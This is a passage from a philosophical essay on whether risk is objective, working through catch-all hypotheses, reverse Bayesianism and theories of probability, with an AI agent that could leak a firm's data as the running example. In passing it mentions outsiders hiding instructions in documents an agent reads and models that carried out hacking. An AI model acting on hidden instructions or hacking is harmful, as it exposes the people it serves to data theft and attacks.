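Neither argument seems strong enough for its conclusion. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile even if it never breaks. Its fragility is a present fact about what could happen to it later, and the same is true of the boulder's weak support. As for Solberg and Njå, if possible future states exist, then whether the boulder could hit the couple doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Whether a hit would be bad might need interpreting, though the couple presumably think it would be. Solberg and Njå's argument therefore supports only the claim that one part of a risk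 statement is subjective.

A story in Persson's *Objektiva risker?* (2003) makes it harder still to equate risk with people's opinions or with later events. The physician Max von Pettenkofer rejected the theory that bacteria cause disease. After Robert Koch discovered the cholera bacillus, Pettenkofer drank a test tube of it in public to prove him wrong. By the account Persson quotes, he stayed perfectly healthy and boasted about it for the rest of his life. Pettenkofer saw no risk and came to no harm, but it would be strange to conclude that he took no risk. The drink was risky because cholera bacteria can harm the human body, and they had that capacity before he picked up the tube.

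### The case for construction

Scholars who call risk a social construction do not generally deny that hazards such as falling boulders exist. Merkelsen quotes Slovic as saying that people invented the concept of risk to help them understand and cope with dangers and uncertainties. *Ethical intuitions about risks* (2007) quotes Slovic's view that laypeople sometimes lack information about hazards, but that their idea of risk is much richer than the experts' and reflects legitimate concerns that expert assessments typically omit.

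The German sociologist Ulrich Beck went further, arguing in his book on the "risk society" that because risks are "risks in knowledge", risks and perceptions of them are one and the same. *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* (Beck 2009) describes risk as a relation between at least two people, one who makes a decision and another who bears the consequences and can hardly defend himself against them. A formula that contains only probabilities and losses leaves out that relation. It would assign the same risk to two factories with identical accident figures, even if the owners lived beside one and far from the other.

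Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the role of science in politics, wrote in 1999 that the social sciences had changed the meaning of risk. Risk had been something physical that only experts could measure, and had become something that both experts and laypeople construct from history and experience. She concluded that assessing risk is a social and political exercise, even when the methods look purely technical.

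The best reason to take this seriously is that people usually learn about modern risks through somebody's assessment. Nobody can see the chance of a reactor accident. Persson points out that experts make choices at every step of an assessment, including how to structure the problem, which consequences to count, and how to relate the dose of a substance to the harm it does. He discusses a table in which the Swedish rescue services listed what they considered real risks, measured by the yearly probability that an exposed person dies. This measure treats all deaths alike, which is a defensible choice but not a physical fact. It gives a motorcyclist's death the same weight as a death from influenza, though the motorcyclist chose to ride and the patient did not choose to fall ill, and a sudden death from a meteorite the same weight as a slow one from smoking.

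Aven responded to Beck and Jasanoff in a 2025 University of Stavanger podcast. He said Beck's view "does not make sense," because perceptions of risk can include feelings, such as how much someone dislikes an outcome, and a professional assessment should not. He agreed with Jasanoff about assessments. An analyst who says the likelihood of a fatal event is below 1%, and that the supporting knowledge is strong, is making a judgement in a particular social setting. Scientific procedures can reduce social influences on that judgement but cannot fully remove them. But Aven said it doesn't follow that the concept of risk is itself a social construction, and he gave Rosa's definition as an example of one that isn't.

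Aven's argument is stronger than Beck's. Persson quotes the anthropologists Åsa Boholm and Celio Ferreira on asbestos in Sweden. Builders worked with it for many years before anyone discovered that it was strongly carcinogenic, and Boholm and Ferreira say that the risk to those workers existed long before the discovery. If a risk and the perception of it were the same thing, the discovery would have put the workers at risk. A constructivist could avoid this conclusion by saying that the builders had been in danger all along and that the danger became a risk once people recognised it, which would fit Slovic's use of the words. But then the constructivist and the realist agree about what happened to the builders and disagree only about whether to call the danger a "risk" before it was recognised.

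Aven's reply to Jasanoff achieves less, because he accepts most of what she says. Governments act on risk assessments rather than on the concept of risk, and his claim that the concept is objective does not mean that a published risk figure is objective too. He also does not assume that the experts' figure is the better one. He said in the same podcast that experts often consider only probabilities, expected values and historical data, and that laypeople's judgements sometimes reflect uncertainties the experts have left out.

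Merkelsen objects that Slovic and his colleagues deny that there is any real risk, while also reporting that laypeople's perceptions of risk are biased. If there is no real risk for a perception to match, it is unclear what a biased perception departs from. Slovic could reasonably answer that people misjudge other things that are real, such as how many deaths a given cause produces in a year. But then at least some of what goes into a risk judgement can be right or wrong.

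### Facts and values in one figure

Hansson (2010), in *Risk: objective or subjective, facts or values*, argues that risk depends on physical facts but is not determined by them alone. He considers the purely objective and purely subjective views to be failed attempts to simplify a complex concept. He thinks the real task is to identify the factual and evaluative components of a risk statement and understand how they fit together.

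The AI agent from the running example shows what that work involves. In the firm's table, a possible data leak adds $0.2m to the year's expected loss. That figure has at least four components.

| Component | Fact or value? |
|---|---|
| The agent is able to open the confidential files | Fact |
| The probability of a leak is 0.02 | Offered as a fact, but it rests on an analyst's judgement |
| A leak would cost $10m | Mixed: fines and lost customers are facts, but what the customers' privacy is worth is a value |
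| The right thing to do is to multiply the two numbers | Value: it treats a rare large loss as equal to a common small one |

Risk researchers tend to overlook the last row because multiplying losses by their probabilities looks like mere arithmetic. Hansson (2005) notes that studies of risk perception typically treat the expectation value as the "objective risk" and compare it with what people say. These studies assume that an objective level of risk exists and that this method can calculate it. Hansson objects that weighing losses by their probabilities is itself normatively controversial.

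Persson mentions that some risk researchers treat probabilities and possible consequences as basic qualities of a risk, and its badness as a secondary quality that depends on an observer, as many people think colour does. A tomato looks red only to creatures with suitable eyes, but that doesn't make its colour a matter of opinion. The comparison works fairly well for badness, but the overall view also depends on probabilities being basic qualities, which the second row of the table gives some reason to doubt.

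### Separating the risk from its description

Wilson and colleagues hold that risk is objective but its measurement is inter-subjective at best, a view they take from a 2011 joint paper by Aven, Renn and Rosa. "Inter-subjective" means that people who share evidence and standards may agree on a measurement, although nobody can get it from observation alone. This compromise let Rosa maintain that risk exists without an assessor, while Aven and Renn could maintain that every statement about its size involves one.

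The position is coherent because it answers two separate questions. *A framework for understanding risk based on the concepts of ontology and epistemology* (Ylönen and Aven, 2023) distinguishes ontology, which is about what reality is, from epistemology, which is about how people can know it. Someone can give a realist answer to the first question without giving one to the second. In the earlier notation, whether there is any risk depends only on the circumstances c, as long as c includes the people at stake and what they care about. The amount of risk, A(c, F), also depends on the frame F.

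In August 2026, Wilson and colleagues applied the distinction between a situation and its description to software that helps employers choose whom to hire. They normally use "risk" to mean the description, because that is what people who build and use AI evaluations need. Following Aven and Renn, they define risk as having two parts, severity and uncertainty. They reviewed how researchers test hiring software for fairness and found that only one of 21 common fairness metrics could express uncertainty as a probability. 75% of the time, the researchers reported results without estimating how much they might vary. Most of these evaluations therefore described how unfair a tool was on average, but not how likely it was to be unfair in use.

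The split secures the claim that risk exists, but only if the claim rests on evidence that the thing can cause the loss. Wilson and colleagues base it on the unpredictability of AI models, which is not enough. Nobody can perfectly predict what a grass snake will do either, and it still can't poison anyone. For some AI systems, the evidence exists. The hacking that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 showed that the models involved were capable of hacking in those circumstances. This doesn't depend on how anyone lists outcomes or measures a loss, so the claim that risk exists still holds when the argument moves from step 4 to step 7.

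This establishes little, however, because kettles and stairs also carry risk in this sense. People who call AI inherently risky usually mean that the risk is large, or larger than that of other technologies, and the split between situation and description deliberately counts both claims as description.

The fairness example shows how much the descriptions can differ. Under a convention that Wilson and colleagues discuss, a hiring process is unfair if it selects any group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. If a tool picks 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio is 0.75, so the result is unfair. Suppose another hypothetical tool has an average ratio of 0.85, which varies between hiring rounds along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. The probability that a given round is unfair is then about 16%. With the same average but a standard deviation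 of 0.10, it would be about 31%. This is why it matters that so many researchers leave out the variation.

The 80% line comes from legal precedent and tradition. Wilson and colleagues say there is currently no empirical evidence that it captures unfairness better than 70% or 90% would. With the standard deviation at 0.05, moving the line to 70% lowers the probability of an unfair round to about 0.1%, and moving it to 90% raises it to about 84%. Three auditors using these three lines could agree on every fact about how the tool behaves, and that it may treat applicants unfairly, but still report risks of 0.1%, 16% and 84%.

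## Second check: is the list of outcomes complete?

The three auditors disagreed about which hiring rounds were fair, but each had a complete list of outcomes, since a round is either fair or unfair. Analysts who study accidents seldom have a complete list. In the argument against inherent risk, step 5 is that independence from a frame may depend on having such a list, and step 6 is that nobody can have one.

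A probability is a share of a fixed total, so it needs a list of outcomes. If the outcomes exclude one another and cover every possibility, their probabilities must sum to 1. In the running example, the 0.879 chance of no incident came from subtracting the probabilities of outage, leak and spread from 1. That gives the chance of no incident only if nothing else can go wrong. The 0.879 is the probability of "none of these three", which includes both quiet years and any disaster the analyst failed to imagine. Counting its loss as zero means assuming that there are no such disasters.

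### The reactor study and the "other" category

The critics who called the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) incomplete objected to an assumption of this kind. In Kaplan and Garrick's paraphrase, they worry only about the scenarios that the analysts haven't thought of, so they will never trust the results, however careful the work. Kaplan and Garrick concede that this is a valid point about risk analysis, but they deny that it is a reason not to build reactors. Anyone who decides against a reactor must do something else, and an analysis of that alternative will have gaps too. Kaplan and Garrick conclude that the gaps cannot count against one option in particular.

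That reply is incomplete, because although every option has unlisted scenarios, some options may have more of them, or worse ones. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) describes a choice between two medicines for the same condition. Patients have taken one for some time, while the other is newly approved and did better in tests. A patient could bet that the new medicine is more likely to work and still take the old one, because she thinks the new one is more likely to have undiscovered side effects. A firm choosing between an AI agent and software it has run for ten years faces much the same choice.

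Kaplan and Garrick also try to improve the analysis with the "other" entry they allow among the triplets. This residual category, s_(N+1), contains everything the list leaves out, which makes the list logically complete. They admit that this looks like a trick, but they argue that it replaces an emotional question about the unknown with the quantitative question of what probability the residual category should have. They answer it with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. The evidence is that no scenario of this type has occurred yet.

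They give no worked figures, but the calculation is short. Suppose that firms have run agents like the one in the running example for a total of 100 agent-years, and nothing outside the list has happened. Let θ be the unknown probability of an unlisted incident in one agent-year, and treat the years as independent. The probability of 100 quiet years is then (1 − θ)¹⁰⁰, and Bayes' theorem combines it with a prior, which says how plausible each value of θ was before the evidence came in:

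posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × (1 − θ)¹⁰⁰

The probability of an unlisted incident in the next agent-year is the average of θ under the posterior. This average depends on the prior, and statisticians who know very little about θ commonly use one of two. The uniform prior treats all values of θ alike. The Jeffreys prior gives more weight to values near 0 and 1, and has the advantage that the answer stays the same if the analyst replaces probabilities with another scale, such as odds.

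| Prior | Before any evidence | After 100 quiet agent-years |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/2 | 1/102, or 0.98% |
| Jeffreys | 1/2 | 0.5/101, or 0.50% |

More quiet years lower both figures without bringing them into agreement. After 10,000 agent-years they are about 0.010% and 0.005%, so one is still twice the other. Kaplan and Garrick would presumably say that the prior should come from shared background knowledge, but for scenarios that nobody has thought of there is little such knowledge to share. (Which earlier systems count as "agents like this one" is a question about reference classes, and belongs to the third check.)

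A more serious flaw is that the evidence would be present whatever happened, so it cannot show much. As Kaplan and Garrick remark, if an unlisted scenario had occurred, the analysts would have put it on the list. Suppose that two incidents nobody had foreseen took place during the 100 agent-years. The analysts would have added both to the list, the residual category would still have a record of zero, and the uniform prior would still give 0.98%. It would be fairer to count every incident that was not on the list when it happened. With two of those, the uniform prior gives 3/102, or about 2.9%. *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, by Steele and Stefánsson, describes a similar approach by the economists Grant and Quiggin, in whose model the probability of the unknown depends on how limited a person's awareness has proved in the past.

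### A category with no known loss

Even with a good estimate of its probability, the triplet for the residual category lacks its third entry, the size of the loss, because a record of quiet years contains no information about how bad an unlisted incident would be. The firm's listed scenarios have an expected loss of $0.8m. The following figures show how much the missing entry matters to the firm, assuming that the residual category's probability is subtracted from the 0.879 chance of no incident.

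| Probability of an unlisted incident | Total expected loss if it costs $10m | Total expected loss if it costs $1,000m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $0.81m | $1.8m |
| 0.0050 (Jeffreys prior) | $0.85m | $5.8m |
| 0.0098 (uniform prior) | $0.90m | $10.6m |

At a probability of 0.001, the residual category is no more likely than spread, but a loss of $1,000m would add $1.0m to the total expected loss, more than doubling it. The quiet years give the firm no reason to estimate that loss at $1,000m rather than $10m or $10,000m.

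Karni and Vierø add an abstract consequence, "none of the above", to the list of things an action might lead to, and show how a person's choices can reveal the value she places on it. They call this value the utility of the unknown. It measures the chooser's attitude, not the harm, and is lower for someone who fears undiscovered consequences than for someone who finds them exciting. Two patients on the same new medicine could value the unknown quite differently while facing the same undiscovered side effect. The amount in this part of a risk statement therefore depends on who is judging.

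### The catch-all hypothesis

Statisticians had already faced the same difficulty in assigning probabilities to hypotheses. *The "catch-all" factor* (Barnard, 2015) reprints a 1962 discussion in which the statistician George Barnard argued that probabilities add up to 1 only if all possibilities are included, and that nobody can ever list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, replied that one can always complete the list with "something else", which usually has a very small probability. Kaplan and Garrick later gave the same answer about reactors. Barnard then asked Savage for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else", which nobody can know because "something else" doesn't predict anything in particular.

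Philosophers call this entry the catch-all hypothesis, a name that Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, credits to Abner Shimony. Salmon's example is the nineteenth-century dispute over whether light consists of particles (T₁) or waves (T₂). Physicists could assume that the two theories were not both true, but they could not be sure that either was. They therefore needed a third hypothesis, T₃, that both were false. Bayes' theorem cannot do without it, because the probability of each theory given the evidence E is a fraction of a total taken over all the hypotheses:

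P(T₁ | E) = P(T₁)P(E | T₁) / [P(T₁)P(E | T₁) + P(T₂)P(E | T₂) + P(T₃)P(E | T₃)]

The last factor, P(E | T₃), is the one that Barnard asked about.

Suppose an engineer at the firm notices unusual traffic leaving the servers at night. Beforehand, she gave a probability of 0.2 to a leak by the agent, 0.7 to a harmless backup and 0.1 to something else. A leak would produce such traffic with probability 0.6 and a backup with probability 0.1. If L is the probability that "something else" would produce it, the probability of a leak is now 0.12 / (0.19 + 0.1L). That is 63% if L is 0 and 41% if L is 1, and she cannot tell where between the two it lies. However, the odds of a leak against a backup are 12 to 7 whatever L is. Barnard likewise held that evidence can favour one named hypothesis over another but cannot determine the odds on a hypothesis "as against the rest of the universe."

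Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian, thought this was irrelevant. He held that every probability is conditional on the hypotheses suggested so far, and that statisticians will add new ones when people propose them. Barnard replied that two probabilities of one third are not comparable if they are conditional on different lists of hypotheses. Egon Pearson added that people start out knowing their figures are conditional but forget this when they reach the answer.

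Readers of AI risk studies could easily make Pearson's mistake. Touzet and colleagues report that published AI risk scenarios tend to cover a single domain, such as cyberattacks or biological threats, and usually omit part of the chain from hazard to harm. If two such studies each estimated a 1% risk, a reader could compare the figures only by knowing what each study had left out.

Savage knew that a list of outcomes can look complete when it isn't. The question "What is the melting point of californium?" seems to have one possible answer for each temperature, but californium might turn straight into gas or soften like glass. He called the simplified model that a person builds for one decision a "small world", and contrasted it with the "grand world", which includes everything that could matter. Karni and Vierø describe how someone planning a journey might build a small world. She lists the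 routes and means of transport, then the ways the trip could turn out, and considers only combinations of those. Her list may lack an outcome that nobody could have conceived of, or one that she knew about and forgot.

Forgotten outcomes are easier to deal with. Touzet and colleagues review several engineering methods for finding them. A fault tree starts from a harm and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from one event and works forward through the success or failure of each safeguard. A firm that used both would probably have a longer list, but neither method can show that the list is complete.

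Steele and Stefánsson question whether a catch-all makes sense. "Everything else" seems to require a set of all possibilities minus the known ones, and a person who cannot describe some possibilities can hardly have the whole set in mind. They concede that this objection may rule out too much, because people have beliefs about many things they cannot spell out exactly. They are more confident that it is not obvious a rational person must include a catch-all. If the firm left it out, it would again be assigning a loss of zero to everything unlisted, which seems worse than including a vague entry.

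### Complete lists that give different answers

Closed outcome sets are nevertheless easy to find. The list "no loss, up to $1m, more than $1m and up to $10m, more than $10m" covers every possible loss as a matter of arithmetic. "Catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" also cover every outcome. So the part of step 6 about outcome sets is false as a claim about logic. A critic can still make the weaker claim that nobody has a closed list of scenarios specific enough to estimate one by one, which is usually true for new technologies.

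Even a complete list of outcomes doesn't determine their probabilities. One old way to assign them is the principle of indifference, which says that someone with no reason to think any outcome more likely than another should give them all the same probability. The probability it gives that AI will cause a catastrophe this century depends on how the possibilities are divided, which is known as partition dependence.

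| Closed outcome set | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe; none | 1/2 |
| Catastrophe by misuse; catastrophe by accident; none | 2/3 |
| Catastrophe; none, with an international treaty; none, without a treaty | 1/3 |

All three lists are complete, provided that "accident" covers every catastrophe that nobody intended. With m kinds of catastrophe and n kinds of non-catastrophe, the principle gives catastrophe a probability of m/(m + n), so an analyst could get any fraction between 0 and 1 by dividing either group into more kinds. The principle works for dice because the six faces are physically alike, but misuse and accident have no comparable similarity.

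The same problem affects Kaplan and Garrick's residual category. The 0.98% figure came from a uniform prior on the probability of a single "other" entry. If the analyst splits that entry into unlisted misuse and unlisted accidents, and treats all ways of dividing the probability among misuse, accident and neither as equally plausible, the chance of an unlisted incident after 100 quiet agent-years is 2/103, or 1.9%. The estimate changes even though the evidence is the same and both lists are logically complete.

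*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø 2010) discusses a theory by Ahn and Ergin in which a person's probabilities depend on how events are described to her, so the probabilities of the parts can add up to more than the probability of the whole. To be consistent, someone who gives catastrophe a probability of 1/2 and then divides it into misuse and accident should make sure that the two parts still add up to 1/2. But consistency doesn't tell her and a colleague who started from the three-entry list which of them should change their probabilities. They would need evidence about how likely the outcomes are, and the third check covers where that evidence could come from.

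### When the list grows

If nobody can finish the list, perhaps what matters is whether the existing entries still hold when a new one is added. Textbook Bayesian learning has no rule for adding possibilities, because it only uses evidence to remove them. Karni and Vierø point out that discoveries often add possibilities. Columbus presumably considered that he might reach India, turn back, lose some of his ships or sink, but he could not have included finding a new continent.

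Their rule for such cases, reverse Bayesianism, is that the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities. For any two old possibilities s and s′ that had some probability to begin with,

new P(s) / new P(s′) = old P(s) / old P(s′)

They derive the rule from assumptions about choice. The main one is that a discovery does not change how a person ranks two options that differ only in their results under the old possibilities. Suppose the firm realises that its agent could sign contracts in the firm's name, and gives this a probability q of 0.05. Every old probability then shrinks by 5%, so an outage is still five times as likely as a leak. Outage falls from 0.10 to 0.095, leak from 0.02 to 0.019, spread from 0.001 to 0.00095, and no incident from 0.879 to about 0.835.

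The rule does not supply q. Karni and Vierø defend this by noting that ordinary Bayesian theory does not supply a prior either. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, propose an extra assumption that narrows down the new probabilities. Even without q, the rule would be very useful if it always held, because an analyst could compare two listed scenarios without worrying about later additions to the list.

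Steele and Stefánsson argue that it does not always hold. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late, and you become convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. You now rationally consider an affair less likely relative to an ordinary warm friendship than you did before, although both were on your list from the start.

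In that case the list expands to include something new. The rule can also fail when a person only divides the existing entries more finely. A filmgoer wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy realises that its language might be easy or difficult. She expects easy language because she thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded, and she associates easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely to her than before. In both examples, the new possibility is evidence about the old ones. The same could easily happen to the firm. If an engineer realised that outsiders could hide instructions in the documents the agent reads, she might reasonably think that most of them would want to steal data rather than crash servers. She would then raise the probability of a leak relative to an outage, and the five-to-one ratio would no longer hold.

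Some defenders respond by splitting the process in two. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues that a theory must first describe how a person's set of possibilities changes, and only then how her beliefs extend to the new set. Steele and Stefánsson had considered a different two-step defence, in which the ratios hold at the moment of discovery and change just afterwards. They rejected it because nothing happens between the two steps to prompt the second one. The rule is also fragile because a person with even slight doubts about her original probabilities may not appear to follow it (Schipper 2025).

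Steele and Stefánsson accept a narrower version, in which the probabilities of two old possibilities keep the same ratio if the new possibility is not evidence about either. The examples rule out any stronger version, so an analyst has to argue for stable ratios case by case.

A new entry's probability has to come from entries already on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a newly discovered disease, which doctors move out of the catch-all "some unknown disease" and list separately. If all of the new entry's probability comes from the catch-all, the other entries can stay as they were. But in their later paper, Karni and Vierø observe that a discovery can also increase people's sense of how much they don't know. Mapping a region of the Earth left fewer regions to explore, whereas discovering the structure of DNA raised questions that nobody had been asking.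 In cases like DNA, the catch-all becomes more probable and the older entries become less probable.

### What an incomplete list can support

Both cases allow a useful conclusion about the firm. Its expected loss has a listed part and an unlisted part:

expected loss = (sum of pᵢxᵢ over the listed scenarios) + q × (average unlisted loss)

If losses cannot be negative, the total is at least as large as the first part, however bad the unlisted incidents are. When the unlisted category takes its probability from the chance of no incident, the listed scenarios keep theirs, and the firm's expected loss is at least $0.8m. When every old entry shrinks in proportion, as reverse Bayesianism requires, the expected loss is at least (1 − q) × $0.8m, which is $0.792m if q is 0.01 and $0.72m if q is 0.10.

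This lower bound fails if unlisted outcomes can include gains that offset losses. For example, a 0.001 chance of an unforeseen $1,000m windfall would bring the firm's total to −$0.2m. What counts as a gain depends on the baseline, which the fourth check examines. The bound can also fail if the old probabilities don't keep their ratios. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend reverse Bayesianism to discoveries that rule out something previously thought possible. If the firm's discovery also ruled out spread, the remaining listed scenarios would contribute no more than about $0.3m. Finally, the bound depends on the estimated probabilities and losses, so it will not persuade assessors who disagree about whether spread is possible. The fifth check examines that disagreement.

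Within those limits, step 5 is too strict. We can show that the risk is at least a certain size without a closed list of scenarios, but to show that it is at most a certain size, we need either a closed list or an upper limit on what the unlisted scenarios could contribute. Suppose the firm wants to assure its insurer that its expected loss is below $2m. The listed scenarios account for $0.8m, so the unlisted ones must contribute less than $1.2m. If the probability of an unlisted incident is 0.98%, as the uniform prior implies, the firm would have to show that such an incident would cost less than about $122m on average, and it has no data on unlisted incidents.

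An incomplete list is therefore a bigger problem for the claim that an AI system is safe than for the claim that it is dangerous. The scenarios missing from the Reactor Safety Study gave its critic good reason to suspect that the risk was higher than the study's figures, but were not by themselves a reason to suspect that it was lower.

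## Third check: where do the probabilities come from?

The firm's expected loss of $0.8m depends on a 0.02 probability that the agent leaks data, and so far only an analyst's judgement supports that number. According to step 2 of the argument, no fact about the world makes such a number correct. Whether that is true depends on what a probability is, and philosophers have proposed several answers.

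| Interpretation | What "the probability of a leak is 2%" means |
|---|---|
| Frequency | 2% of deployments like this one have a leak |
| Propensity | The agent and its surroundings have a tendency of strength 2% to produce a leak |
| Best-system chance | The best overall theory of what happens in the world gives a leak 2% |
| Credence | Somebody believes to degree 0.02 that the agent will leak |
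| Logical or objective Bayesian | The available evidence supports a leak to degree 0.02, whoever considers it |

An older "classical" interpretation divides probability equally among the possible cases. It relies on the principle of indifference, which, in the second check, yielded three different probabilities for the same catastrophe.

### Frequencies and tendencies

Risk researchers use "objective risk" to mean frequencies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Frequencies are arguably independent of the assessor, because anyone can count. But the firm wants to know about its own agent next year, and a count describes other agents in the past. The entry contrasts components whose failure rates engineers know from long experience with new types of component, whose rates experts have to estimate. An AI agent is more like a new component.

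Even in a long record, the frequency of an event can differ from its probability. Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, points out that if every toss of a coin has the same chance of heads, there is some chance of getting any proportion of heads. Similarly, if each of 200 deployments independently had a 2% probability of a leak, there would be exactly four leaks (2%) only about 20% of the time. Some frequentists therefore define probability as the frequency in an endless series of repetitions. Lewis replies that tossing a coin forever might produce any of countless series, so there is no single series that would result.

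Propensity theorists, such as Karl Popper, hold that the probability is a physical tendency. Bradley (2017), in *Are objective chances compatible with determinism?*, quotes an example from Gillies about a coin biased towards heads. On the Moon, where gravity is weaker, the bias would probably have less effect, making heads less probable. The probability therefore belongs to the coin together with its surroundings, as weight does. If the agent and the firm's servers jointly have a propensity to leak, the risk depends on circumstances but not on who describes them, and a defender of inherent risk needs only that. However, Loewer (2001), in *Determinism and Chance*, notes that many find such tendencies mysterious, and that it is hard to see why they should guide anyone's beliefs.

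### The Principal Principle

Lewis thought he could state exactly how chances should guide belief, even without knowing what they are. His rule, the Principal Principle, is:

C(A | X and E) = x

Here A is an outcome, X is the proposition that the chance of A at a given time is x, and E is any "admissible" evidence. C stands for the credences that a reasonable person would start with before any evidence. Someone who is certain that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads should believe to degree 0.5 that it will. Although a record of 86 heads in the last 100 tosses may well show that she should not have been so certain, as long as she is certain she should keep that credence, because past tosses are evidence about the next one only because they are evidence about the chance. A reliable witness's report of how the coin landed is inadmissible and overrides the chance, because it bears directly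 on the outcome.

People who are unsure of the chance should take an average. If the firm's engineer thinks the chance of a leak is equally likely to be 2% or 10%, her credence in a leak should be 6%, and the firm's expected loss becomes $1.2m.

If chances of this kind exist, step 2 is false for probabilities. An analyst who is certain that the chance of a leak is 2% when it is really 10% is mistaken, just as if she had misread a thermometer. Chances would also explain how Paul Morantz could be at risk without knowing it. For Lewis, chances change over time. He describes a walker who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 with a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. The chance falls to 26% after some bad turns, then rises to 78%, and is 100% once she arrives. Similarly, Morantz's chance of being bitten by a snake that day could have been low in the morning and high once the snake was in his mail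 slot, even though his beliefs stayed the same.

The Principle doesn't show that chances exist. Lewis thought the concept of chance was indispensable, and said of our failure to understand it, "so much the worse for us." He wanted chances to depend only on particular events. In the best-system account, which he later adopted, the best theory of the world's whole history is the one that best combines simplicity, informativeness, and fit with what happens. The chances are whatever probabilities that theory contains.

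Lewis had rejected an idea like this in the 1980 paper, because the winning theory can assign a chance to a future in which it would not have won. For example, a theory that gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads also gives a tiny chance to a future in which nearly all coins land heads, where a different theory would win. He eventually dealt with this by amending the Principle.

Best-system chances don't depend on what anyone believes about the leak, but they do depend on how much weight simplicity gets against fit. Somebody has to set that weight unless one theory is so far ahead of the others that the weighting makes no difference. A clear winner is plausible for radioactive decay but less plausible for AI agents, since they have existed only briefly and most of their history is presumably still to come.

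### If the future is already settled

A world is deterministic if its state at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. Popper and Lewis both held that such a world cannot have objective chances between 0 and 1. Loewer thinks neither gave much of a reason, and he offers one. A being who knew the laws and the complete initial state could work out every later event, so probabilities could only describe other people's ignorance. This is why the boulder in the first check was a problem for Rosa.

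One reply is that the world is not deterministic, but physics has not settled the matter. Bradley lists both deterministic and indeterministic versions of quantum mechanics. Lewis believed that even coin tosses are chancy, because air resistance depends partly on chemical bonds that form and break by chance. Even if particles behave by chance, that does not guarantee a useful chance of a leak. Language models usually generate words using random numbers, but computers typically produce those numbers by a fixed procedure, so anyone with the program and its starting value could predict them.

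A better reply starts from the fact that physics needs probabilities even though its basic laws may be deterministic. In Loewer's example, an ice cube sits in warm water, and Newton's laws allow some arrangements of the molecules in which the cube would grow. Physicists say nobody ever sees this because such arrangements are overwhelmingly improbable. Loewer argues that if this probability were only a scientist's degree of belief, it could not explain why the ice melts, since the ice would melt whatever the scientist believed. He therefore extends the best-system account to cover probabilities. Adding a probability distribution over initial states to Newton's laws makes the theory much more informative and only slightly less simple, so the distribution belongs in the best system even if the world is deterministic.

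Briggs, in *Why Lewisians Should Love Deterministic Chance*, adds that deterministic chances seem to be everywhere in casinos and evolutionary theory. Glynn likewise defends them by appealing to the probabilistic laws of sciences other than fundamental physics.

Lewis's view and these replies differ mainly in which facts they hold fixed. Lewis showed that, given his Principle, the chance of an outcome equals the credence any reasonable person would have in it if she knew the world's complete history so far and how chance depends on that history. In a deterministic world, her credence would be either 0 or 1. A physicist who conditions on the temperature of the water, but not on the position of every molecule, gets probabilities between 0 and 1. Meacham (2005), in *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, argues that Lewis's theory conflicts with the chances of statistical mechanics,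 and that philosophers have not agreed on which evidence is admissible.

So a realist can say that a bite was likely but not certain, given that a live rattlesnake was in the mail slot and a hand was reaching in. Presumably, most ways of filling in the remaining details end in a bite. The claim that a bite was likely is about the snake and the hand, not anybody's opinion, but it is true only relative to that description. The probability would be different under a more detailed one.

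### Probability as belief

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti thought that people have degrees of belief and mistakenly project them onto the world as objective probabilities. In the 1974 preface to his *Theory of Probability*, he wrote "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST" and compared belief in objective probability to belief in the cosmic ether, absolute space and time, and fairies and witches. Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)* reproduces the preface with comments.

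Determinism made no difference to de Finetti. He imagined someone forecasting the digits in a table of numbers. The digits could be random, or they could be the 2,001st to 3,000th digits of π, which are fixed and which anyone could in principle compute. A forecaster who doesn't know the digits is uncertain either way, and for him only her uncertainty matters.

De Finetti needed a way to measure these beliefs, and used the rates at which people would bet. Nau (2001), in *De Finetti was Right*, observes that such rates can reflect both what a person believes and how much she values money in different situations. For example, a manager whose firm would be close to bankruptcy after a leak might pay $300,000 for a ticket worth $10m in that event, even though she thinks a leak is only 2% likely. Her betting rate of 3% would reflect both her belief and her firm's need for cash after a leak. Later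 theorists have tried to separate the two. If they cannot, even the probability column of a risk table partly reflects what people value.

If de Finetti is right, step 2 holds for probabilities. His only firm requirement is coherence, meaning that a person's credences obey the rules of probability and so do not commit her to bets that lose whatever happens. One analyst can coherently give a leak 0.02 while another gives it 0.6. Loewer objects that the beliefs of a particular person, however eminent, have no scientific importance unless they are correct, and that to be correct they must match something. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, replies that the usual objections overlook central parts of de Finetti's philosophy. An instrumentalist treats probabilities as tools for handling uncertainty, so asking what they match may be the wrong test. (Shared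 data can bring two analysts closer together, and the fifth check explains when.)

Objective Bayesians such as Jaynes remove this freedom by requiring the same credence from everyone with the same evidence. Risk then depends only on the evidence, as it did for Kaplan and Garrick. This view has two weaknesses apart from the problems with indifference. Loewer points out that it would require the same probabilities however the world behaved. Even in a world where ice cubes in warm water always grew, it would still be overwhelmingly probable that they melt. Lewis doubted that anyone could list enough requirements of reasonableness to determine a single set of credences. Obeying the rules of probability, not ruling anything out in advance, and expecting the future to resemble the past are all sensible, but many sets of credences satisfy all three.

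### Two leak rates for one agent

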